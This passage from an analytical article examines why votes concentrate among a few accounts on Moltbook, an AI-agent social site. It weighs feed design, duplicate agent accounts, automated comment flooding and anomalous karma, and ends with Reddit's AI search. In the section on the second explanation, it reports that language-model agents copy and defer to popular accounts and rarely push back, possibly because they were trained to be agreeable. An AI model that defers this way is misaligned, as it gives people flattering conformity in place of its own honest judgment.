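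They also conclude that what an agent writes does not affect its votes, but their evidence does not establish this. Length and links are poor measures of whether a post is interesting. Length did strongly predict whether a post got any response: 17 percent of posts with ten words or fewer got one, compared with 85 percent of those with at least 500. The correlation may also be low because the counts are so uneven. For example, one post had a reported 99,463 comments and only two upvotes.

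In De Marzo and colleagues' data, a post's upvotes correlated more strongly with its author's karma (rank correlation 0.48) than with its number of comments (0.32). But upvotes on a post also add to its author's karma, so part of the first correlation is automatic.

### Four explanations

Moltbook's design is one possible cause of the concentration. Its feed can rank posts by score, so a few votes could put a post in front of many agents that check the feed soon afterward. The site's instructions clearly affect behavior. Every example post in them used the community "general", which received 63 percent of all posts. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell by 88 percent.

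The evidence on voting instructions is weaker. Around March 1, Moltbook told agents to upvote everything they "genuinely enjoy". The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5 to 60.9 percent. The data cover only a few days after the change, and Moltbook rewrote the rest of the checklist at the same time.

Li and colleagues found that agents' choice of communities also depended more on the site's structure than on individual tastes. They used nine weeks of activity to predict which new submolts each agent would join in the tenth. Recommending the most popular submolts worked better than a standard method for learning each user's preferences, and using the agents' profiles didn't help. Agents may have joined the most popular communities because they were popular or because the instructions directed agents to them.

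Price and colleagues suggest a second explanation, that language models learned from human writing to defer to popular accounts. They add that training models to be agreeable may make them reluctant to push back. Downvotes, which commonly damp the feedback, made up only about 0.3 percent of votes in De Marzo and colleagues' data, compared with typically 10 to 20 percent on Reddit.

Experiments support the idea that language models follow others readily. In a search game described in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents built on language models copied other players more often than people did. Their copying was also less closely tied to success. The correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it did was 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two statistical search programs. In the Music Lab rerun by Hashemi and colleagues,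 success was less predictable among language models than among people. Neither result shows that this tendency comes from human text, because later training or the wording of the task could also cause it.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook did not shift their later posts toward those that had received more upvotes and comments, so they don't seem to have learned from votes what to write. A reinforcing loop on the site would therefore have to work through what agents see and choose.

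Duplicate accounts are a third explanation. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. If one person's 88 agents all upvote the same post, the public count doesn't show that the votes share an owner. Most registered agents never posted or commented, but they could still have voted.

Automated flooding affected the comments. De Marzo and colleagues found that 0.8 percent of posts held about half of the comments in their dataset, mostly repetitive messages from a few accounts. They excluded these posts from their analysis. Price and colleagues found 413 posts with an identical title, which looks like a coordinated campaign. Neither finding shows how many votes were fake.

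The last explanation is that some votes or karma came from outside the normal voting system. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points but only four posts. Since no post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had more than 7,858 upvotes, those four posts could account for at most about 31,000 points. If the rest came from comments, the agent would have received nearly a quarter of all comment upvotes on the site.

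Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that such accounts got their karma externally. But the karma could also have come from huge early vote counts, like those in Price and colleagues' sample, if Moltbook later removed the posts or reset their votes without adjusting karma. Those early votes might have been genuine, automated or the result of a software fault.

### What the data cannot separate

In Price and colleagues' sample of Moltbook accounts, the earliest quarter averaged 1,692 upvotes (median 21) and the latest quarter averaged 1.9 (median 1). Early accounts may have gained from a reinforcing loop, but they also had more days to post and fewer competitors at first. Their owners may have been more skilled, and Moltbook may have promoted them. Each of these explanations could account for the early accounts' success, and each also predicts that a few accounts will get most of the votes.

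Moltbook's public data don't include who cast each vote, so researchers can't distinguish many independent votes from the votes of one owner's many agents. The data also don't record which posts an agent saw before voting, so researchers can't separate the effect of a post's appeal from that of its position in the ranking. And because voting on Moltbook has played out only once, they can't tell from the data whether the same posts would win again.

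Moltbook could test the effect of its feed by showing posts in random order to some agents and by score to others, as Lerman and Hogg did with people. Hiding the vote counts from half of each group would separate social influence from position bias. Finding duplicate accounts would require the site's private records of who owns each agent and how it voted.

### Reddit's AI search

Software can also reinforce popularity ranking without voting, by choosing which comments people read. A September 2026 audit found that Reddit's AI search, which answers questions using what people have written on the site, disproportionately uses comments that already have many upvotes. Upvotes may not be the only reason, since these comments may also tend to be more relevant or easier to find.

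This would create a new reinforcing loop only if some readers opened the original thread from the answer and upvoted the chosen comments. Suppose 10,000 people read an answer, 3 percent open the thread and 2 percent of those upvote the comment. The comment would gain six votes. That would hardly matter to a comment with 2,000 votes, but it could change the order in a small thread. Reddit's "Best" order for comments has no time term, so new votes can still improve an old comment's position.

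If most people read the answer and leave, the search only brings more readers to comments ranked by old votes. A comment that got an early lead years ago, deservedly or not, would gain new readers without gaining votes. Those readers would have less chance to correct a bad ranking, because they wouldn't vote on the comment or see the ones below it.

A preference for highly upvoted comments is consistent with both possibilities. Researchers could tell them apart by tracking votes on comments that the search starts to use and on similar comments of the same age that it doesn't use. Reddit could measure this more directly by randomly leaving some suitable comments out of its answers.
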